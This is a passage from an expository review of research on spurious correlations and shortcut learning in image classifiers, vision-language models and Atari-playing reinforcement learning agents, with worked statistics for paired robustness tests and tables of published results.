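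Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested whether saliency maps show what an agent depends on in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change lowered the agent's reward by a different amount, but the score stayed about as prominent in the maps. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps were useful for choosing what to test, but did not show how much the agent depended on the score. The researchers also reviewed 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other papers had based on such maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

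Saliency maps can also miss a cue or falsely flag one. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps revealed a visible tag if the tester already suspected it and examined images that contained it. The maps were less effective for a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a cue in models that did not rely on it. In a study with 200 participants, none of the three explanation methods helped people who had not been told about the cue detect that a model relied on it. Saliency maps did not help people who had been told, either. A method that measures the influence of a concept the user names did help them, but only when the cue was visible.

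### Scores for paired tests

Suppose a model attempts 400 items, each in an original and an altered version. Let b be the number of items that it gets right in the original and wrong after the change, and c the number that go from wrong to right. The net drop is (b − c)/400, in percentage points, and the flip rate is (b + c)/400. Here are two invented cases:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong (b) | 40 | 31 |
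| Wrong to right (c) | 20 | 29 |
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Net drop | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 361/60 ≈ 6.0 | 1/60 ≈ 0.02 |

Both alterations change the outcome on 60 items, but only case A's changes go mostly in one direction. Wang and colleagues distinguish robustness, which the net drop measures, from consistency, which the flip rate measures. Reporting only the net drop in case B would hide the fact that the alteration changed 60 outcomes.

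McNemar's test asks whether the imbalance between b and c is larger than chance would usually produce. It ignores the 340 items whose outcome stayed the same. If the alteration had no overall effect, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic, with a standard correction for small counts, is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For case A the statistic is (20 − 1)²/60, or about 6.0. Chance alone produces values above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and values of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time. For case B the statistic is (2 − 1)²/60, or about 0.02, a value that chance often produces. When fewer than 25 items change, Wang and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. If 8 items get worse and 2 improve, for example, the probability of an imbalance at least this large in either direction is about 11%, so even a four-to-one split is weak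 evidence.

Relative degradation is the net drop divided by success on the original items. If the model in case A got 320 of the 400 originals right, its success fell from 80% to 75%, a relative degradation of 6.25%. If it got only 100 right, the same 5-point drop takes it from 25% to 20%, a relative degradation of 20%. Grigsby and Qi average this measure over many altered versions to compare agents that start from different levels of reward. The measure is unreliable when original success is very low, because a few items can then change it greatly. It can also understate a failure when guessing earns a high score. A two-way classifier that falls from 95% to 50% is doing no better than guessing, yet its relative degradation is only 47%. Blüml and colleagues correct for this by first subtracting the score of random play.

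Flip rates need a baseline if the model acts partly at random. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every item, its outcomes would differ between two runs on about 32% of items (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if the tester changed nothing. Testers can measure this baseline by running the original items twice.

Some testers instead run each task several times. Wu and colleagues run it three times in each condition and report Pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once. This reduces the effect of one unlucky run, but it can make a drop in success look smaller or larger. If the runs are independent and the chance of success in each falls from 80% to 50%, Pass@3 falls only from 99% to 88%. If the chance falls from 20% to 10%, Pass@3 falls from 49% to 27%, a drop of 22 percentage points instead of 10.

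### Single steps and full episodes

A one-step test gives the model a still image and scores one response. Wang and colleagues use such a test to separate grounding errors from bad planning and earlier mistakes. The test does not show whether the agent would notice and correct a wrong click.

The same drop in single-step accuracy can cause a large or small drop in task completion, depending on whether the agent can recover from errors. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any error ends it. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes about 60% of its tasks. If an alteration lowers its accuracy to 90% per step, it finishes about 35%. If the agent can instead undo one error at each step and try again with the same chance of success, completion falls only from about 98% to 90%.

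An agent can also succeed in both the clean and altered runs but take different steps. Wu and colleagues measure this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's steps into the other's, then dividing by the number of steps in the clean run. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about eight edits for every ten clean steps. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation, since two clean runs of the same agent would also differ. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the agent that completed the most altered tasks also had the highest average. That agent may have taken detours and recovered, while an agent that gives up early can have a low average.

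Full episodes are harder to score and to interpret. Once the agent acts differently in the clean and altered runs, the screens differ too, so the comparison no longer isolates the original change. Each run also has to be judged a success or a failure. Wu and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.5, which agreed with human judges on task completion in 94% of the cases they checked. If its errors are more common in one type of run than the other, they could account for a net drop of a few points in success rate.

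## Image classifiers: background, texture, size and position

Much of the early controlled evidence on backgrounds comes from two datasets that researchers made by cutting up photographs. Researchers use ImageNet-9 to measure how much ordinary classifiers use the background. In Waterbirds, they deliberately built a strong correlation between background and label into the training data to test what a network learns from it.

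### ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds

*Noise or Signal* introduced ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The paper also introduced seven altered versions of the dataset. Three lack the object, one shows the object on black, and three place the object on a background from another image, which comes from the same class, a random class or the next class in the list, depending on the version.

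Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of the original test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers also tested whether networks trained on whole pictures used the background. Networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on random backgrounds than on same-class backgrounds, and those trained on just the nine classes were 13 to 22 points less accurate. The researchers could not explain why the nine-class networks did worse. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

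More accurate networks were better at identifying the class from the background alone, but they generally lost less accuracy when the background changed. Averages over random backgrounds do not show the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network assign the object to the background's class. The most misleading insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Most insect backgrounds misled the network far less often, so the 87.5% figure, which comes from a deliberate search for failures, does not describe ordinary use.

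Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs labelled by species and placing them on backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on land and water, so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. To calculate average accuracy, the researchers weight the four combinations by their share of the training data, so the standard network described earlier could have a high average despite scoring only 60.0% on its worst group.

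That network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised some of the exceptions. A network that had seen each training image only once had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. This fits the two-input model, in which the cue dominates early in training and the exceptions matter later. When the researchers strongly penalised large weights, the network could no longer fit every exception. Its average accuracy was 95.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was 21.3%.

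The same problem appears in unedited photographs. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

### How accuracy falls as the background becomes less related

In ImageNet-9, a background either matches the object or does not. Bersch and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as object and background become less related. They removed the original object from 1,137 scenes and inserted objects from 918 classes. For each scene, they ranked the objects by how far their classes were from the class of the original object. They measured this as the distance between the two classes' weights in a classifier's last layer, averaged over ten classifiers, because similar classes tend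 to have similar weights.

In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, and was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for differences between individual objects and backgrounds, but its shape changed when they took distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or from a model's representation of the class names. The result therefore concerns similarity as image classifiers learn it, which may differ from similarity as people judge it.

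Some backgrounds had the opposite effect. Natural scenes mostly made unrelated objects harder to recognise, while in human environments accuracy more often rose as objects became less related to the background. The researchers suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they didn't test this.

They also examined where the errors arise inside a Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token collects information from the patches for the final answer. The researchers read each patch token as if it were an answer to see which class that part of the image supported. In most of the additional errors on less related backgrounds, few patches supported the correct class. In other errors, many patches supported the correct class but the extra token did not.

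In this second kind of error, the correct class was among the network's top five answers 98.7% of the time. The researchers wrote a rule that replaced the top answer with the runner-up when the two scores were close, the classes were not too similar and the patches supporting the runner-up formed a compact cluster. Among 75,000 test images, the rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, though the researchers had used the same images to choose the rule. Some failures on unusual backgrounds therefore seem to occur when the network combines its evidence, after it has detected the object.

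### Searches for spurious features in ImageNet

The tests so far check for a cue someone already suspects, but each ImageNet class may have its own cues. To find them at scale, researchers have looked for the internal features a network uses for a class and asked people whether each feature is part of the object.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tested such features by adding random noise to the spurious region of each image. With noise on one background feature of the loggerhead turtle class, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 96.9% to 23.1%. The accuracy of CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and captions from the web, fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. These are selected examples, and noise could lower a network's accuracy even if it didn't use the background as a cue. But they show that a network can classify almost every image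 of a class correctly while depending heavily on what surrounds the object.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked the images in each class by how strongly they showed the class's spurious cues, then measured the gap in accuracy between the two ends of the ranking for 89 models. The gap varied greatly between classes. Models with different designs tended to have large gaps in the same classes (for a typical pair of models, the correlation across classes was 0.69), which suggests that the cues come largely from the data.

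### Texture and shape

An object's surface texture can also act as a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The 1,280 images covered 16 everyday categories and were made only from source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly.

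People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Answers that matched neither were common for both people and networks because many of the images were hard to recognise.

The preference depended on the training data. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network that could only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, so small details are often enough to classify them. On the repainted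 images, the figure fell to 10.0%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to several parts of the experiment. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a "chair texture" could include recognisable parts of chairs. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger area. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

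Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for the shape of parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping most edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people classified the images by choosing from written class names. The following table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

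| | Overall shape disrupted | Shape of parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. Comparisons within a column avoid the problem of unequal strength. In the texture column, the basic ResNet-50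 lost about 20% of its accuracy while people lost 2%, so that network still depended on texture more than people did.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outlines of those bottles as local shape. Both studies found that CNNs can often recognise an object without its overall outline. Neither treats a preference for texture as a fixed property of CNNs, and Geirhos and colleagues changed it by training on different images.

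They do disagree about whether surface patterns matter more than small contours, and about which kind of test measures reliance. Both sets of results can be correct, because a network could lose little accuracy when its texture information is weakened and still choose texture over shape when the two conflict. The two-input model from earlier similarly coped with a missing cue but not with a reversed one. The suppression test is more relevant to blurred or faded images, and the conflict test to objects with misleading surfaces.

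Texture is also a core feature in some tasks. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, where classes such as fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy much more on these images than on everyday photographs. Removing colour reduced accuracy most on medical images, probably because colour helps identify some diseases and tissues.

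### Object size and position

Photographers usually put their subject in the middle and make it large. In ImageNet, the labelled object covers about half the picture on average and is rarely in a corner. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested whether classifiers rely more on the background when the object is small or off-centre. To build their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut out the rectangle around each object and filled the hole with image-editing software. They then pasted the rectangle at one of three sizes in the centre or top right corner of either its original background or one from a different class.

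These are the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five models in their main comparison, which classified 85.9% of the unaltered images correctly:

| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

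Small objects are harder to recognise on any background, and a wrong background also reduces accuracy more when the object is small. Changing the background of a centred object lowered accuracy by 12 points at the largest size and 39 points at the smallest. Size mattered more than position. Some of the drop may come from the pasting method, since each object was cut out as a rectangle with a little of its original scenery, which blends in better with its own background.

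In a harder version, the researchers took backgrounds from ten classes that a network could easily identify from the background alone, such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball. The pasted objects came from nine dog breed classes and the box turtle class. With the largest objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base was right 79.8% of the time on the objects' own backgrounds and 17.0% on the misleading ones. ResNet-50 misclassified all of the smallest corner objects on misleading backgrounds.

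Modern training recipes reduced reliance on local shape in the study by Burgert and colleagues, but they had mixed effects here. Fatima and colleagues compared a basic ResNet-50 with one trained on images that had been randomly altered, partly erased and mixed together. The second model was more accurate when the largest objects were in the centre on their own backgrounds (72.9% against 65.9%), but less accurate when they were in the corner on other backgrounds (36.4% against 46.6%). This resembles other cases in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data, a common remedy, did little better on the hardest images than ordinary fine-tuning on the new dataset.

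### Does training on web data remove the problem?

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each possible class, so it can do a new task without further training. Its training data contain far more varied scenes than ImageNet, which might make any one background a less useful cue.

CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds depended on the background. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The background that helped with one kind of bird hurt with the other, so rough edges around the pasted birds can't explain the difference. CLIP had not been trained on the skewed Waterbirds images, so it must have learned the association between birds and scenery elsewhere.

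CLIP seems to depend less on spurious cues than older classifiers do. *From What to How* (2025) compared it with linear classifiers on spurious images, including examples of 50 known cues from an earlier search of ImageNet. CLIP was better at telling these images from real members of the class, and larger versions were better still. It did worse than the linear classifiers when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when a picture contained misleading text. CLIP's advantage also depends partly on how people adapt the model, since *Spuriosity Rankings* found that it became significantly less robust when researchers trained a new final layer for it on ImageNet.

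CounterAnimal tests CLIP on unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animals, split into an easy set with common backgrounds and a hard set with unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points lower on the hard set. But when the researchers isolated the animals from their backgrounds before classification, the gap hardly changed for some models, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. The background therefore cannot be the only cause.

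Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by examining individual errors. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from CLIP's attention and measures how much the match between the image and the label weakens. They classify an error as background-driven if the most important patches are mainly outside the object. One version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. By these figures, background-driven errors account for little more than one point of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and the poses of some species also differed between the sets.

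The low figure may understate the effect of backgrounds. When Bersch and colleagues showed models a background without its object, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class. A background could therefore change which of two similar animals a model picks, even when most of the evidence comes from the animal itself, and this method would not classify the error as background-driven. Still, CounterAnimal divides its images according to CLIP's accuracy, so a gap between the sets is expected and does not by itself measure background reliance.

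Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to separate the possible causes. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made further versions of each picture by changing the object's scale, viewpoint, orientation or position, for a total of 396,000 images. Changing only the background lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points. These drops also include the effect of any damage the editing model did to the objects.

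The researchers tested 18 CLIP-type models. In the following table, B, L, H and bigG indicate increasing model size, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. Smaller patches capture finer detail.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, scale also changed | Background-driven errors, new background | Background-driven errors, scale also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
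| B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
| bigG/14, LAION | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| H/14, DFN, high resolution | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

The last two columns give background-driven errors as a share of all errors. For the best model (the last row), they rose from about 6% of all images to 18% when the scale changed. This agrees with Fatima and colleagues' finding that backgrounds matter more when objects are small. Changing the viewpoint lowered the best model's accuracy even further, to 36.7%, but left the share of background-driven errors almost unchanged at 16.8%. Unfamiliar viewpoints therefore seem to make the object itself harder to recognise, while small objects also make background-driven errors more likely.

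Larger models were generally more accurate, but they still made background-driven errors. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that carefully selected training data, such as DataComp, reduce reliance on backgrounds, but their results only partly support this. Among the L/14 models, the one trained on DataComp had fewer background-driven errors after a scale change than the one trained on LAION (30.2% against 35.5%), but OpenAI's original model did equally well. The B/32 model trained on DataComp had the highest share of background-driven errors of all 18 models.

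### Models that answer questions about images

Newer vision-language models can answer open-ended questions, and cues other than backgrounds can also mislead them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected examples from real mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as probable cases of a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those.

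For each of the 194 suspected correlations, the researchers generated ten new images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. For example, a model may answer that it is raining when someone holds an umbrella in sunshine, so one set of sunny scenes would include an umbrella and the other would not. The researchers kept the 124 correlations for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The most visually prominent thing in the picture misled the model in about 37% of these cases, and objects that often appear together did so in 33%.

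Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models on the original questions, the generated images with the cue, and a random selection of other questions from the same sources. Six of them are shown here:

| Model | Original questions with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
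| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o scored low because the researchers selected questions it had already got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative and suggest that models from different companies tend to be misled by the same pictures. The last column uses different questions, which may be easier for other reasons, so it is not a paired comparison. The generated images without the cue would make a fairer comparison, but the researchers used them to select the cases, which guarantees a large difference for at least one model.

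The 124 cases are only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share of errors caused by spurious cues is probably higher, because the process kept only clear cases and relied on GPT-4o to recognise them first. SpuriVerse is better evidence of the variety of these errors than of their frequency. The newest models tested on it, o3 and o4-mini, came out in early 2025, so its scores do not describe the models people use at the end of 2026.

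Warning a model about misleading cues helped somewhat. Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 11B on generated images with some of the cues helped more, raising its accuracy from 41.6% to 80.0% on original questions that involved other cues. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models use shortcuts to get many ordinary questions right. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because that answer was always wrong in its training images.

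### Background as useful context

Reducing a classifier's reliance on backgrounds can lower its accuracy on ordinary images, because backgrounds are often informative. For about 35% of the test images in *Noise or Signal*, a standard network classified the original correctly but failed when the same object appeared on a random background. This figure probably overstates how many images need their background, because a random background can mislead a network as well as remove a helpful cue. In the same study, a network trained on images with random backgrounds was 22.3 percentage points more accurate than the standard network when every background came from the wrong class, but less accurate on the original photographs.

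The background helps a classifier most when the object itself gives little information. A misleading background also does the most harm in these cases, as it did with the smallest objects in the test by Fatima and colleagues. A classifier that ignored the background would avoid being misled but might lose much of its accuracy on small objects in their usual surroundings.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, who objected to treating every background correlation as spurious, propose using both the object and its background. Their system locates the object, makes separate predictions with and without the surrounding scene, and then combines them. It can still use the scene when the object is unclear, and developers can change how much weight the scene receives without retraining the part that recognises the object.

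## Agents trained in games and simulated control

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from that paddle, which is larger than the ball and probably easier for a network to detect. The estimate is good enough to win easily, as long as the opponent keeps following the ball.

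### Freezing the opponent in Pong

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered Pong by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had won that game by an average of 16.0 points. Against the frozen opponent they lost by an average of 12.6, while random play loses by about 20. New agents trained against the frozen opponent won by 18.1, so the altered game was not too hard for this kind of network.

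Hiding the opponent's paddle can also expose the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could no longer catch the ball when the paddle was hidden or frozen. Unlike freezing the paddle, hiding it makes the screen look unusual.

Saliency maps do not reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. A good player would also attend to all three, since knowing the opponent's position helps in aiming a shot.

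How much an agent depends on the paddle varies. In the larger 2025 study of HackAtari, Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms, and five produced agents that lost to the frozen opponent by 13 to 18 points. Agents trained with the sixth, IMPALA, won by 9 points in the ordinary game and by 6 in the altered one. The test settings also affect the results. C51 was one of the five losing algorithms, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), C51 agents beat the frozen opponent by 18 points. That margin fell to about 1 when the game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, a standard way of making Atari games less predictable.

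### Changing a game by editing its memory

HackAtari is software for making such altered games. The source code of the original Atari games is not public, so researchers cannot rewrite the rules directly. HackAtari instead overwrites values in the emulated console's memory while the game runs. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Finding the right cell can take some work. *Pong* stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells but immediately overwrites any change to one of them, so researchers have to change the other to move the paddle.

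By 2025 the collection had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of 33 games. The six algorithms in the 2025 study all learn from screen images. DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN estimate how much future reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the probability of each action directly. Every agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and was not trained on the altered version.

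The human study described earlier covered one variation of each of 15 games. Of the 160 people who completed it, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who stopped playing or had technical problems. (The paper gives 134 in one place, but 128 matches its account of the exclusions.) The table shows average scores in the original game and then in the altered one.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
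|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling: only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
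| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid: limited shooting | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
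| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| StarGunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the six, but its performance still fell by more than 50% on 10 of the 15 games. Bowling is one of the ten, even though IMPALA's raw score rose, because the researchers subtract the score of random play. With only the top two pins, random play earns about 90, more than IMPALA's 62.

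Blüml and colleagues conclude that a network's design affects robustness more than the training algorithm does. IMPALA's advantage is weak evidence for this because the paper's descriptions of the networks differ. According to the main text, IMPALA has a more complex network than the other agents, but according to the appendix, the PPO agents use the same style of image encoder.

The participants were not expert players, and the agents started far ahead of them in most games. A beginner has more room to improve than an agent that already wins Pong by 18 points. After the change, PPO lost at Pong by 15 and people lost by 12, so the agents had fallen to roughly a beginner's level. People also had the advantage of reading instructions before they played. The example reproduced in the paper states that all the cars in *Freeway* are stopped.

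### Changes of colour alone

Most of these changes affect gameplay, but five of the variations that Blüml and colleagues tested change only colours and so leave the best strategy unchanged.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Random play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 1 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 |
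| Breakout: all blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 1 |
| Freeway: all cars are black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 0 |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 1,476 |

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of blocks, the effect depended on which objects changed. Recolouring the blocks made little difference to these three agents, while recolouring the ball and paddle reduced DQN and PPO almost to the level of random play. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, all three did worse than random play.

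The choice of colours also matters. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested PPO agents on three other palettes for River Raid. Two palettes reduced the average score from 7,849 to about 400, but the third reduced it only to 5,759. Testing on a single recoloured version can therefore make an agent look either very fragile or fairly robust, depending on the palette.

An agent's performance can drop after recolouring even if it did not rely on a spurious cue. In unmodified Boxing, one boxer is white and the other black, and the agent can tell from the colour which one it controls. A person who sees a red boxer can press a key and watch which figure moves. The agents never had to learn to identify their boxer this way, because the colours were always the same in training.

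### What failing an easier game shows

Blüml and colleagues argue that when an agent fails at a modified version of a game that people find no harder than the original, it must have learned to choose its actions for the wrong reasons. The objection raised earlier is that an easier game can still look unfamiliar, which might make an agent fail even if it has learned no shortcut.

Results from Space Invaders support this objection. The player shoots at rows of descending aliens from behind shields. Moving the shields one pixel to the right reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels reduced it to 475. People often fail to notice such a small shift. Unlike the opponent's paddle in Pong, the shields' usual position is not an obvious substitute for other information. The agent may have memorised what the screen looks like when it should move or shoot.

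But agents sometimes score higher on unfamiliar images. When the researchers stopped the flying enemies from moving in the shooting game StarGunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's rose from 166,881 to 878,106, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why the results differ this much from one change to another and from one agent to another.

Some failures probably come from a rule that was sensible in training. MDQN normally scored 34 in *Freeway*. It scored 40 when all the cars were parked at the edge of the screen, but only 0.4 in another version where the cars were also stationary but some were in different positions. An agent that had learned to wait for cars to pass would produce these results because it would wait forever behind a parked car. Such a rule is too narrow, but it does not depend on an irrelevant part of the image.

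In other games, the change takes away the agent's source of points. In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey and earns points along the way by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize attacking enemies over rescuing the joey. With no monkeys or falling coconuts, every PPO agent scored zero. This shows that the agents had not learned the route to the joey, but it is little evidence of how they use visual cues.

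Retraining helps to separate these cases. Delfosse and colleagues compared PPO agents trained on the original game with others trained on the altered one, and tested both on the altered version:

| Altered game | Trained on the original | Trained on the altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 456 | 2,228 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stay still | 265 | 991 |
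| Kangaroo: no enemies | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 0 | 0 |

In *Pong*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Frostbite*, the network could learn the altered game, so the failure came from its training on the original. In *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong*, even agents that had not trained on the original scored zero. They probably never reached the goal by chance, so they received no reward to learn from.

Agents' failures in easier versions of games therefore prove less than Blüml and colleagues claim. A failure shows only that the policy depends on something that the change disturbed and people do not need. Even in Pong, where the change affects only the suspected cue, the score does not show what the agent was doing when it missed the ball. Recording whether its paddle moved towards the height of the opponent's paddle or of the ball would provide more direct evidence.

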